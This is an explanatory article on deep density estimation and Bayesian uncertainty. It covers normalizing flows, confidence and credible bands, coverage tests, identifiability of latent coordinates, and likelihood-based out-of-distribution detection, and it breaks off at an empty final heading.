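# Interpretability and honest uncertainty in deep density estimation, and what Bayesian methods offer

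## What is a deep density estimator, and what does a Bayesian one add?

Density estimation means estimating a probability distribution from a finite sample drawn from it. For continuous data, the distribution is described by a probability density, a non-negative function whose integral over any region gives the probability that a new data point lands there. A deep density estimator uses a neural network, trained on samples, to assign a density to any possible data point, such as a photograph or the record of a particle collision. Scientists use these densities to generate new data, flag unusual points, and compare explanations of an observation. Ordinary training produces one density, while a Bayesian method produces a probability distribution over many candidate densities. The amount of disagreement among the candidates indicates how well the data determine the density.

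### The histogram and its limits

The simplest density estimator is the histogram. Suppose every data point lies between 0 and 1. Cut the interval into $M$ equal bins, count the points in each, and give every $x$ the density

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{M}{n} \times (\text{number of points in the bin containing } x),$$

where $n$ is the sample size. With 1,000 points and 10 bins, a bin that holds 150 points gets a density of 1.5.

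The choice of $M$ is a tradeoff between systematic error and variance, and *Density Estimation* (Chen, 2025) bounds both. If the slope of the true density never exceeds $L$, the systematic error from treating the density as flat within each bin is at most $L/M$, a bound that shrinks as the bins get narrower. The variance, which comes from random sampling, is roughly proportional to $M/n$, so it grows as the bins get narrower. In the example, the height of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. With 100 bins, a bin of the same height would hold only about 15 points, and the standard error would be about 0.38. The best number of bins grows as the cube root of $n$, so it only doubles when there is eight times as much data.

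A histogram works tolerably in one dimension but fails in many. With ten variables, ten bins per axis make ten billion bins, nearly all of them empty for any realistic sample. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* include a theorem showing that if we know only that the density's slope is bounded, no estimator's worst-case squared error in $d$ dimensions can shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ with $n$ data points. Ignoring constants, Balakrishnan (2016) calculates in *Lecture 19* that a squared error of 0.1 takes about 32 points in one dimension and a million in ten. Smoother densities are easier to estimate, but the number of points needed still grows quickly with dimension. *The curse of dimensionality* reports that a kernel estimator, which places a small smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps up, needs 63,096 points in eight dimensions to match the accuracy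 of 100 points in one.

The theorem applies to neural networks too, but they can do better on real data, which are not the worst case. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out that a low-dimensional subspace often describes such data well, and that designers can build known symmetries into the network. A deep density estimator's success therefore depends on how well the network's structure matches that of the data, and the fitted density alone cannot confirm that the match is good.

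### How a neural network defines a density

A network can output any number for any input, whereas a density must be positive and integrate to one. Taking the exponential of the output makes it positive. Making it integrate to one requires dividing by its integral, which nobody can compute over thousands of dimensions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the main families of models as different ways around that integral.

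A normalizing flow avoids it by starting from a density that already integrates to one and moving the probability about. Draw a point $u$ from a base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and pass it through an invertible, differentiable network $T$ to get $x = T(u)$. The density of $x$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, write as

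$$p_x(x) = \frac{p_u(u)}{|\det J_T(u)|}, \qquad u = T^{-1}(x).$$

$J_T$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $T$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $T$ scales a tiny volume around $u$. Spreading the same probability over a larger volume lowers the density, so we divide by this factor.

A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent standard Gaussians and set

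$$x_1 = 2u_1, \qquad x_2 = e^{u_1}u_2 + u_1.$$

To find the density at $x = (2, 1)$, we first invert the map, which gives $u = (1, 0)$. The base density there is $e^{-1/2}/(2\pi) \approx 0.0965$. Since $x_1$ does not depend on $u_2$, the Jacobian is triangular, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, $2 \times e \approx 5.44$. The density at $x$ is therefore $0.0965/5.44 \approx 0.018$. At $x = (-2, -1)$, the inverse is $u = (-1, 0)$, where the base density is the same, but the determinant is $2/e \approx 0.74$, so the density is about 0.13. The two points have equal density in the latent space, the internal coordinates $u$, but their densities in the data space differ more than sevenfold.

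In a real flow, a neural network computes the scales and shifts, and designers stack many such steps and add up the logarithms of the determinants. The triangular form saves computation, because a general determinant in $D$ dimensions takes on the order of $D^3$ operations and a triangular one takes only on the order of $D$. Papamakarios and colleagues prove that a flow can in principle turn a Gaussian into any density that is positive everywhere and has differentiable conditional probabilities. They also warn that such results concern what flows can represent and don't guarantee how they behave in practice.

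Autoregressive models split the joint density by the chain rule, $p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$, and use a network to compute each factor from the coordinates before it. Every factor is a one-dimensional distribution that integrates to one, so the product does too, and the density is exact. The drawbacks are that the coordinates need a fixed order and that sampling is slow, because it generates one coordinate at a time. For continuous data, some autoregressive models are also flows. The worked example above is also an autoregressive model, in which $x_1$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 2, and $x_2$ given $x_1$ is Gaussian with mean $x_1/2$ and standard deviation $e^{x_1/2}$. Multiplying those two densities at $(2, 1)$ gives 0.018 again.

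A variational autoencoder draws a hidden code $z$ from a simple distribution, and a network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution for the data point. The density of $x$ is an average over all codes, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, but this integral is intractable when the decoder is flexible. Training therefore maximises a computable lower bound on $\log p(x)$, using a second network, the encoder, to approximate which codes could have produced $x$. The gap between the bound and the true value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions agree) between the encoder's distribution and the correct one. The model thus defines a definite density, but its users can compute only a lower bound on it. The literature calls the distribution of codes given $x$ a posterior, but it describes uncertainty about the code of one data point,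 not about the density.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data in small steps, and flow-matching models learn a velocity that carries noise to data. *StAD* (2026) describes both through one ordinary differential equation, $dx_t/dt = v_t(x_t)$, which is a flow with infinitely many tiny steps. Along each path the log density changes at the rate $-\nabla \cdot v_t$, the negative of the local rate of expansion. Adding the total change to the log density of the noise gives $\log p(x)$. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives an exact identity for this likelihood, which holds for the true solution of the equation. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the likelihood as typically only approximate. In practice, a computer solves the equation in finite steps and usually estimates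 the expansion from random probes, and the network's $v_t$ is only an estimate of the ideal one. Drawing a good sample typically takes 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the network, and according to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), computing a likelihood takes far more computation than that.

So flows and autoregressive models give an exact density, and the other families give a bound or an approximation. "Exact" refers only to the model's own density. The flow above has a density of 0.018 at the point $(2, 1)$, which we can compute to any precision, but the density that generated the data could be ten times higher there.

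### Why training returns a single density

Most of these models learn by maximum likelihood or by something close to it. Write $p_\phi$ for the density that a network with weights $\phi$ defines. Training searches for the weights that make the observed sample as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average loss

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\phi(x_i).$$

The expected value of this loss on new data is the sum of two parts, as *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) sets out for a climate model. One is the entropy of the data, which measures their spread and which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density to the model, which is the model's actual error. We can observe only the sum. A loss of 3.2 on held-out data could come from a perfect model of data whose entropy is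 3.2, or from a poor model of data whose entropy is 2. A model can therefore score better than its rivals and still be far from the true density.

Maximum likelihood can also overfit when the model is very flexible. Duarte and colleagues note that, without some constraint, the density with the highest likelihood puts all its probability on the training points and none elsewhere, which is the worst possible result on new data. In practice, engineers constrain the network, for instance by stopping training early, and the density they get depends partly on how they do so.

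Whatever restraint is used, training produces one setting of the weights and hence one density. The same is true of diffusion and flow-matching models, which train on a different loss. If the researchers collected a second sample of the same size and trained again, they would get a somewhat different density. The typical size of that difference is a large part of what they want to know, and they can't get it from the trained network alone.

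### What a Bayesian treatment adds

A coin of unknown bias is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads. The prior is a distribution over $\theta$ that expresses what one believes before any toss, and a flat prior treats all values from 0 to 1 alike. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses for each value of $\theta$, so for seven heads in ten tosses it is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to integrate to one:

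$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}.$$

The result is the posterior. Maximum likelihood would give the single value 0.7, while the posterior has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a fair coin is still quite plausible. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation falls to 0.014.

The coin example also shows the difference between data spread and uncertainty about the distribution itself, which are easy to confuse. Data spread is how much the next toss varies. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, its standard deviation is about 0.46 after a thousand tosses, almost the same as after ten. Over the same tosses, uncertainty about the distribution fell from 0.13 to 0.014.

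For a density estimator, the network weights $\phi$ take the place of $\theta$, and each setting of the weights is a candidate density. Averaging the candidates, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the posterior-averaged density

$$p(x \mid \text{data}) = \int p_\phi(x)\,p(\phi \mid \text{data})\,d\phi.$$

This average is a sensible forecast, but it is again a single density. In the coin's case, a posterior centred on two thirds gives the same forecast for the next toss whether it rests on ten tosses or ten thousand. Keeping only the average discards the uncertainty that the Bayesian calculation was meant to provide. One also has to keep the spread of the candidates, for example as a credible band, which is the range of density values at each $x$ that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability.

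Bayes' rule is hard to compute for a deep network. Its denominator is a one-line integral for the coin, but for a network it is an integral over all the weights, which practitioners must approximate. An alternative is to put the prior on whole distributions instead of on a fixed set of parameters. However, in *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models*, an early attempt to build an invertible deep network for density estimation, Rippel and Adams (2013) observed that such methods often required a lot of computation and did not typically scale to high-dimensional data.

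Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Variational Pólya Tree* that deep density estimators are hard to interpret and have no principled way to express uncertainty about the distribution they have learned. A one-dimensional histogram avoids both problems, because each bar covers a known interval and the count in it shows how noisy the estimate is. In a normalizing flow, no individual weight corresponds to a region of the data, and the estimated density has no error bar.

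A posterior provides the missing error bar, but that error bar can be badly wrong. Showing that its bands are honest, meaning that they contain the true density as often as they should, takes separate proof or testing. A posterior helps with interpretation only when the prior is on something a person can read, and a posterior over ten million weights is as hard to interpret as the weights themselves. Xu and colleagues use a Pólya tree, a random density built by repeatedly splitting an interval and giving each half a random share of the probability. Every parameter of such a tree describes a particular interval. But they use the tree as the base distribution of a flow, so the intervals are in the latent space, and a neural network still connects them to the data.

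## What would make uncertainty about a density honest?

A fitted density can differ from the true one for several reasons, and an error bar usually accounts for only one of them. To separate these reasons, suppose we have 100 draws from a Gaussian with known standard deviation 1 and unknown mean. The obvious estimate is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred on the sample mean.

### Data spread, limited samples and wrong models

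As with the coin, data spread and uncertainty about the density differ greatly in size. The next draw typically lands about 1 away from the true mean, while the sample mean misses it by only about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A review by Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, uses the law of total variance to show how the two combine in a forecast:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\phi[\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{new}} \mid \phi)]}_{\text{data spread}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\phi(\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{new}} \mid \phi])}_{\text{uncertainty about the density}}.$$

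The expectation and the outer variance are over the posterior for the parameters $\phi$. In the example, the spread of the data contributes 1 and uncertainty about the mean contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

Neither term includes the error of a model that has the wrong form. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, imagine a rival scientist who supplies a false value for a Gaussian's mean and leaves us to estimate only the variance. Suppose the true mean is 0, the true variance is 1 and the false mean is 1. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the false mean, so it settles at the true variance plus the squared error in the mean, $1 + 1^2 = 2$. With 10,000 draws, the fitted density at $x = 0$ is 0.220 with a standard error of about 0.001, but the true density there is 0.399. More data would shrink the standard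 error but not the gap. The model is misspecified because no choice of variance gives the true density. Benevedes and Thaler call this mismodelling and point out that the coverage guarantees of confidence intervals hold only without it.

In that example, the error doubled the model's estimate of the data's spread. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that errors in neural networks also inflate the estimated noise. They fitted a curve to synthetic data with an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. In one region, the data had almost no noise but the curve was hard to learn. There the networks made a systematic error and overestimated the noise, while the stated uncertainty about the curve stayed low.

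Imperfect training adds its own errors. Retraining on the same data from different random weights gives different densities, which reveals how much the result varies between runs. Retraining cannot detect an error that every run shares, such as the smoothing caused by stopping early. Jiménez and colleagues stress that this shared error can arise even when the network is flexible enough to represent the true density. A posterior over network weights accounts for limited samples but not for this shared error, so it can be narrow and still centered on the wrong density.

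### Bands, coverage and honesty

A band gives a lower limit $L(x)$ and an upper limit $U(x)$ for the density at every $x$. Its coverage is how often it would contain the true density if we drew many datasets from that density and computed a band from each. A 95% band is overconfident if its coverage is below 95%.

A band can "contain the truth" in two senses. A pointwise band has the stated coverage at each $x$ taken separately, while a simultaneous band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. In the earlier ten-bin histogram of 1,000 points, the bar of height 1.5 had a standard error of 0.11. Its pointwise 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 1.28 to 1.72. The chance that all ten such intervals contain the true values is only about $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and with 100 bins it is below 1%. A simultaneous band for ten bins extends about 2.80 standard errors each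 way, which for this bar is from 1.18 to 1.82. A physicist who cares about the density at one chosen energy can use the pointwise band, but a search of the whole range for an unexpected bump needs the simultaneous band. McDonald and Campbell (2021), in *A review of uncertainty quantification for density estimation*, survey both kinds, along with balls, which contain every density within some distance of the estimate.

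These intervals treat the density as flat within each bin. Suppose instead that it rises with slope 1 across the bin, so that at the bin's edge it differs from the bin's average by 0.05. With 1,000 points, this bias is less than half a standard error, and the pointwise interval contains the density at the edge about 93% of the time. With 100,000 points and the same ten bins, the bias is unchanged but the standard error falls to 0.011, so the bias is more than four standard errors and coverage drops below 1%. With slope 4, coverage at the edge is only about 57% even at 1,000 points. The bootstrap, which refits the estimator to resampled data, does not fix this. Hall and Horowitz (2013), in *A Simple Bootstrap Method for Constructing Nonparametric Confidence Bands for Functions*, note that it generally fails to estimate the bias consistently when the estimator smooths in the conventional way.

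So coverage depends on the true density, which we don't know. The statistical sense of "honest" deals with this by requiring the stated coverage in the worst case. Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, posed the problem for curves fitted to noisy measurements, and Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2014), in *Anti-Concentration and Honest, Adaptive Confidence Bands*, apply the idea to densities. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a declared class of densities, such as all those below a certain steepness. A band with stated level $1-\alpha$ is honest for $\mathcal{F}$ if

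$$\inf_{p \in \mathcal{F}} P_p\big(L(x) \le p(x) \le U(x) \text{ for all } x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

$P_p$ is the probability over datasets drawn from $p$, and the infimum is the smallest value over the class. For a 95% band, $\alpha$ is 0.05. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a large-sample version, in which the smallest coverage must reach the stated level as the sample grows.

In that version, we take the worst case over densities at each sample size, before letting the sample size grow to infinity. Suppose the number of histogram bins grows as the square root of the sample size. For any one density of bounded slope, the bias eventually becomes negligible beside the standard error, so pointwise coverage approaches 95%. But if the class allows slopes of any size, then at every sample size it contains some density so steep that the band's coverage falls short of 95%. A user with one dataset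 cannot know whether the sample is large enough for the bias to be negligible. Declaring a limit on steepness solves the problem but makes the band wider, because, as *Adaptive Confidence Bands* explains, the greatest roughness we allow determines how wide a simultaneous band must be.

Simulations can show that a band is dishonest by finding one density in the class where its coverage falls short, but showing that it is honest requires an argument about every density in the class. Good coverage on three test densities therefore doesn't establish that a band is honest over the whole class.

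### Credible bands and confidence bands

A 95% confidence band is guaranteed to contain the true density in 95% of datasets drawn from it. A 95% credible band can look identical on a plot, but it contains 95% of the posterior probability given a single dataset. That probability depends on the prior, and the band is not generally guaranteed to contain the true density in 95% of repeated datasets.

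Return to the 100 draws, and suppose an analyst puts a Gaussian prior on the mean, centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.1. This prior carries as much weight as the data. The posterior is therefore centred on half the sample mean, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and the 95% credible interval extends 0.139 each way. Its coverage depends heavily on where the true mean is:

| True mean | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
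|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 41% |

If we draw the true mean from the prior repeatedly, the average coverage is exactly 95%. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this prior-averaged coverage from coverage at each possible truth, which a confidence interval guarantees. The ordinary confidence interval, the sample mean plus or minus 0.196, contains the true mean 95% of the time, whatever that mean is, so it is honest over all means. A very wide prior would have produced nearly the same interval.

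The prior also matters less as data accumulate. With 10,000 draws, the credible interval's coverage at a true mean of 0.3 recovers to 94%. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, this happens generally when the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, under some regularity conditions. The result needs further conditions for whole densities, whose complexity may grow with the data. For deep networks, whose posteriors are only approximate, Haußmann and colleagues warn that the intervals may be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

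### Why residual tests miss the problem

The true density is usually unknown, so one option is to test a model's uncertainty against held-out data. Xu and colleagues do this for their Pólya tree model. For each coordinate of each data point, they subtract the model's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and square the result, then average these squares. They take a value of 1 to mean perfect calibration and a value above 1 to suggest that the model understates its variance.

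Suppose a model of the 100 Gaussian draws states that its uncertainty about the mean is 0.01, ten times too small. Over repeated datasets, the distance from the sample mean to a new draw has a variance of $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. The model forecasts a variance of $1 + 0.01^2 = 1.0001$. The mean squared standardized residual is therefore

$$\frac{1.01}{1.0001} \approx 1.01.$$

A model that stated the correct 0.1 would score 1.00. A difference of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only when the score is averaged over about 80,000 test points. An error of half a percent in the assumed data spread would also produce a score of 1.01, so the test could not distinguish that error from one in the model's stated uncertainty.

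Checking how often prediction intervals contain new data points is no better than checking residuals. The overconfident model's 95% interval for the next draw contains it 94.9% of the time, but its 95% interval for the mean, only about 0.02 each way, contains the true mean in 16% of datasets. Both checks test the total spread of the forecast, which is nearly all data spread here. A good score is evidence that the total spread is about right, but it is very little evidence about the uncertainty of the density.

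### Coverage curves and what averages hide

To test that uncertainty directly, we have to compare the stated band with the true density. In *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*, Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024) did this with a two-dimensional ring-shaped distribution they designed. They drew five training sets of 10,000 points from it, fitted Bayesian flows to each, and divided the plane into bins of equal true probability. Each fitted model's posterior gives an interval for a bin's probability at a chosen level, say 80%. The coverage in that bin is the share of the five models whose intervals contain the true value. Averaging over the bins and repeating for every level from 0 to 100% gives a coverage curve, which follows the diagonal if the method is calibrated and falls below it if the method is overconfident.

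With five training sets, the coverage in a single bin can take only six values, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The authors average over bins to get a finer scale, and they point out that this lets overconfident and underconfident regions cancel. Suppose that nominal 80% intervals contain the truth 100% of the time in half of the bins and 60% of the time in the other half. The average is 80%, exactly on the diagonal, even though the intervals in the underconfident half are needlessly wide and those in the overconfident half miss the truth 40% of the time, twice as often as stated.

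A better summary averages the absolute gap between each region's coverage and the nominal level. Here the gaps are 20 points above and 20 points below, so the mean absolute gap is 20 points instead of zero. Bieringer and colleagues did something similar by averaging around the ring but not across it, and found that one of their methods had a good overall curve because of this kind of cancellation. This approach needs more computation because each region must have enough repeated fits for its own coverage estimate. Measuring a coverage of 80% in one region to within a standard error of 4 points takes 100 independent training sets and 100 fits.

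### Pulls and substitutes for the truth

A coverage curve records whether an interval missed. A pull also records by how much and in which direction. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Flow*, define it for a learned density as

$$t(x) = \frac{\hat p(x) - p_{\text{true}}(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the learned density and $\sigma(x)$ is its stated uncertainty at $x$. If the errors are Gaussian and the stated uncertainty is right, pulls over repeated datasets follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A mean away from 0 indicates bias, and a standard deviation above 1 indicates overconfidence. In the Gaussian example, the model that states 0.01 has pulls on the mean with a standard deviation of 10. The same error that moved the residual score by 1% is now impossible to overlook.

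Pulls at different values of $x$ from a single fit are correlated, so they are not independent tests. If the sample mean in the example is 0.05 too high and the model's uncertainty of 0.1 in the mean is correct, the pull on the density is close to +0.5 at every point above the centre and close to −0.5 at every point below it. A histogram of pulls over a grid of 250,000 points would show two spikes, although the uncertainty is exactly right. The Gaussian shape appears only over repeated datasets.

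The choice of numerator also matters. Particle physicists compute pulls for networks that learn amplitudes, which they use to calculate the probability of a collision's outcome. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) defines a pull against the noisy training values, which tests whether the network has learned the noise. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) adds a pull against the noise-free truth, which isolates the uncertainty due to limited data. Density estimation is harder because the training set contains only points, without even noisy values of the density.

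Researchers therefore need a known truth or a stand-in for it. The cleanest choice is a distribution they designed themselves, like the ring. Another option is the multiclosure test from particle physics, in which researchers treat a reference model as the truth, generate many synthetic datasets from it, and repeat the whole fitting procedure on each. This test cannot detect misspecification if the reference model belongs to the same family as the model under test, because that family then contains the assumed truth.

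Butter and colleagues build their substitute from the data. They start with a density $q(x)$ that they can compute and train a classifier to tell real points from samples of $q$. If $C(x)$ is the classifier's probability that a point is real, then

$$p_{\text{true}}(x) \approx q(x)\,\frac{C(x)}{1 - C(x)}.$$

In the toy case, $q$ is uniform on a unit square and the true density is $2x_1$. At $x_1 = 0.75$ the true density is 1.5, so an ideal classifier would output 0.6, and $0.6/0.4$ recovers 1.5. The method assumes that the classifier is easier to train than the density estimator. A real classifier also learns from a finite sample, so pulls computed this way include its errors. The pulls are informative only if those errors are much smaller than the uncertainty being tested.

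Held-out data can also serve, but only for the probabilities of bins, and the held-out counts are noisy too. For a histogram, a held-out set as large as the training set is as noisy as the estimate, so the pulls would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 even if the stated uncertainty were perfect. With ten times as much held-out data, the standard deviation falls to 1.05. Bieringer and colleagues point out that setting aside so much data partly defeats the purpose of fast simulation, which is to stretch a small sample that takes a lot of computation to produce.

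## What can be read off a trained neural density?

An error bar on a density is useful only to someone who can tell what the density means. People who call a density estimator interpretable may mean any of four things. Suppose a hospital fits a normalizing flow to its patients' blood tests. A researcher may want to read the shape of the distribution, such as whether the patients form distinct groups and how many belong to each. A physiologist may want meaningful latent coordinates, such as one that tracks kidney function. A doctor may want to know why one patient's results received a very low density. An engineer may want to know what each layer of the network computes.

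The shape is the easiest of these to find, at least in part, because anyone with a trained flow can draw a million samples and count how many fall in a chosen region, such as where two particular test results are both high. This works however opaque the network is.

### Why the data do not fix the latent coordinates

Take again the two-dimensional flow that turned independent standard Gaussians $u_1$ and $u_2$ into $x_1 = 2u_1$ and $x_2 = e^{u_1}u_2 + u_1$. Its latent coordinates look meaningful, because $u_1$ alone determines $x_1$ and also sets the spread of $x_2$. Now rotate the latent plane by 45 degrees:

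$$v_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians. Rotation also preserves areas, so the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant stays the same. A flow that starts from $v$ therefore gives every data point the same density as before. For example, the latent coordinates of the data point $(2, 1)$ change from $u = (1, 0)$ to $v = (0.71, -0.71)$, but its density is still 0.018. However, $x_1$ now depends on both latent coordinates, and neither has a simple role. The two flows have equal likelihood on every dataset, so no amount of data can provide evidence for one over the other.

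Rotation is the mildest change to the latent space that preserves the Gaussian. A twist that turns each point about the origin through an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, say 90 degrees per unit, also preserves it. This twist sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ to $(-2, 0)$, so two points that lay in the same direction now lie at right angles. Straight lines and distances in the latent space therefore have no fixed meaning either.

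Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that the problem is general. Their construction replaces $x_1$ with the fraction of the distribution below it, then $x_2$ with the fraction below it among points with the same $x_1$, and so on through the remaining coordinates. The new coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. Starting from $x_2$ instead gives different coordinates that are also independent. Independence therefore cannot identify the factors that produced the data without further restrictions, such as a linear map with non-Gaussian factors. Rippel and Adams's early deep density model pushed the latent coordinates towards independence and gave each a distribution fixed in advance, with a sharp peak at zero. Those constraints made the latent space easy to sample from, but infinitely many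 other coordinate systems also satisfy them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for models that aim to give each underlying factor its own latent coordinate. For any such model, infinitely many others give the data the same distribution but mix all the factors in every latent coordinate. To test whether a network's architecture could still steer training towards the unmixed version, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

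### Restoring identifiability with extra information

Latent coordinates are identifiable if any two versions of a model that give the same data distribution also have the same latent coordinates, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that an extra observed variable, such as a class label or the time of each measurement, can make them identifiable.

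For example, suppose the patients come from two clinics. In clinic A both latent coordinates have variance 1, and in clinic B the variances are 4 and 1. We require the coordinates to be independent within each clinic. A 45-degree rotation meets this requirement in clinic A, as before. In clinic B it gives both new coordinates a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6 and they are not independent. The difference between the clinics therefore rules out the rotation.

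Ruling out every nonlinear remixing takes more groups. If each of $n$ latent coordinates is Gaussian and its mean and variance both change from group to group, the theorem requires $2n + 1$ sufficiently different groups, so ten coordinates need 21. The data then determine the coordinates up to their order and a separate transformation of each. *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to observe the groups. It assumed a mixture of Gaussians in the latent space and a piecewise linear decoder, and proved that the data determine the latent space up to shifting, stretching and rotating, which preserves the clusters but not the individual axes.

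Another approach is to impose an order on the latent coordinates. Bekasov (2022), in *Accurate and reliable probabilistic modeling with high-dimensional data*, trained flows with nested dropout, which repeatedly discards all coordinates after a randomly chosen position. This forces the early coordinates to carry as much information as possible, so the first few give a lower-dimensional summary of the data.

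All these theorems assume that the model family contains the true distribution and that data are unlimited. Even then, they guarantee only that another team would recover the same coordinates. Someone still has to compare a coordinate with kidney measurements to find out whether it tracks kidney function.

### Density values depend on the units

The density of a point looks more solid than its latent coordinates, since every equivalent flow agrees on it. But it depends on how we chose to record the data. Let $p(x) = 2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so the points 0.1 and 0.9 have densities 0.2 and 1.8. Now record $y = x^3$ instead. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is

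$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p(x)}{3x^2} = \frac{2}{3x},$$

which is about 6.7 at the first point and 0.74 at the second. The order has reversed, although nothing about the two points has changed. The cubing squeezes small values together, which raises their density. Probabilities of regions do not change: $x$ falls between 0.09 and 0.11 with probability 0.004, and so does $y$ between the cubes of those numbers.

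A rule that flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density selects those with $x$ below 0.22 on the $x$ scale, but those with $x$ above 0.97 on the $y$ scale.

The number and location of a density's peaks also depend partly on how the variable is expressed. If the natural logarithm of income is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the density of log income peaks at the median, but the density of income in dollars peaks at 37% of the median.

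In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed that, for any assignment of positive scores to points, bounded away from zero, one can stretch a single coordinate to build an invertible change of variables after which the true density at each point equals its score. They also proved that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

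They also gave an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are close to black and spread over a fairly large volume of colours. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels occupy a volume a thousand times smaller, so they have the same density as the near-black ones. One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and only those have a low density. The white specks stand out in the resulting picture, but a perfect density model would flag the grey ones.

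### Explaining the density of one point

A doctor who asks why a patient received a low density wants to know which measurements are responsible. An autoregressive model multiplies one factor per coordinate, but these factors can't reliably answer the question because they depend on an arbitrary ordering of the coordinates. Suppose two test results are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.9, and a patient scores $(2, 0)$. If the model starts with the first test, that result is 2 standard deviations from its mean, and the second is 4.1 standard deviations from its predicted value given the first. If the model starts with the second test, that result is exactly average, and the first is 4.6 standard deviations from its predicted value. Both orderings give the same density, but each makes a different test look responsible, when strictly the combination of the two results is unusual.

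Flows have a similar problem. The log density of a point is the log density of its latent position plus a volume term. The map that exchanges two points' densities while preserving a Gaussian can be inserted between the base distribution and the rest of the flow. This leaves the density of the data unchanged but changes both terms for those points, so a low density that came from an outlying latent position can now come from the volume term.

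The ratio of two densities does not depend on units, because a change of variables multiplies both by the same factor. In the example of $p(x) = 2x$, the ratio to a uniform background on $x$ is $2x$ both before and after the cubing. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios because the analyst must then state the alternative. A doctor can use an explanation like "This result is 50 times more common among healthy people than among patients with kidney disease." However, the analyst has to specify the background, and the ratio's accuracy depends on both density estimates.

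### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Many researchers expected density estimators to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Training raises the density of the training data, and the total probability is fixed, so the density elsewhere should be low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and evaluated it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

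The usual score is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. Under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 and house numbers scored 2.389. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, so the house numbers' log density was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. The effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Images of a single colour scored best under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Samples from that model never look like house numbers, despite the high likelihood it gives them.

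### Competing explanations

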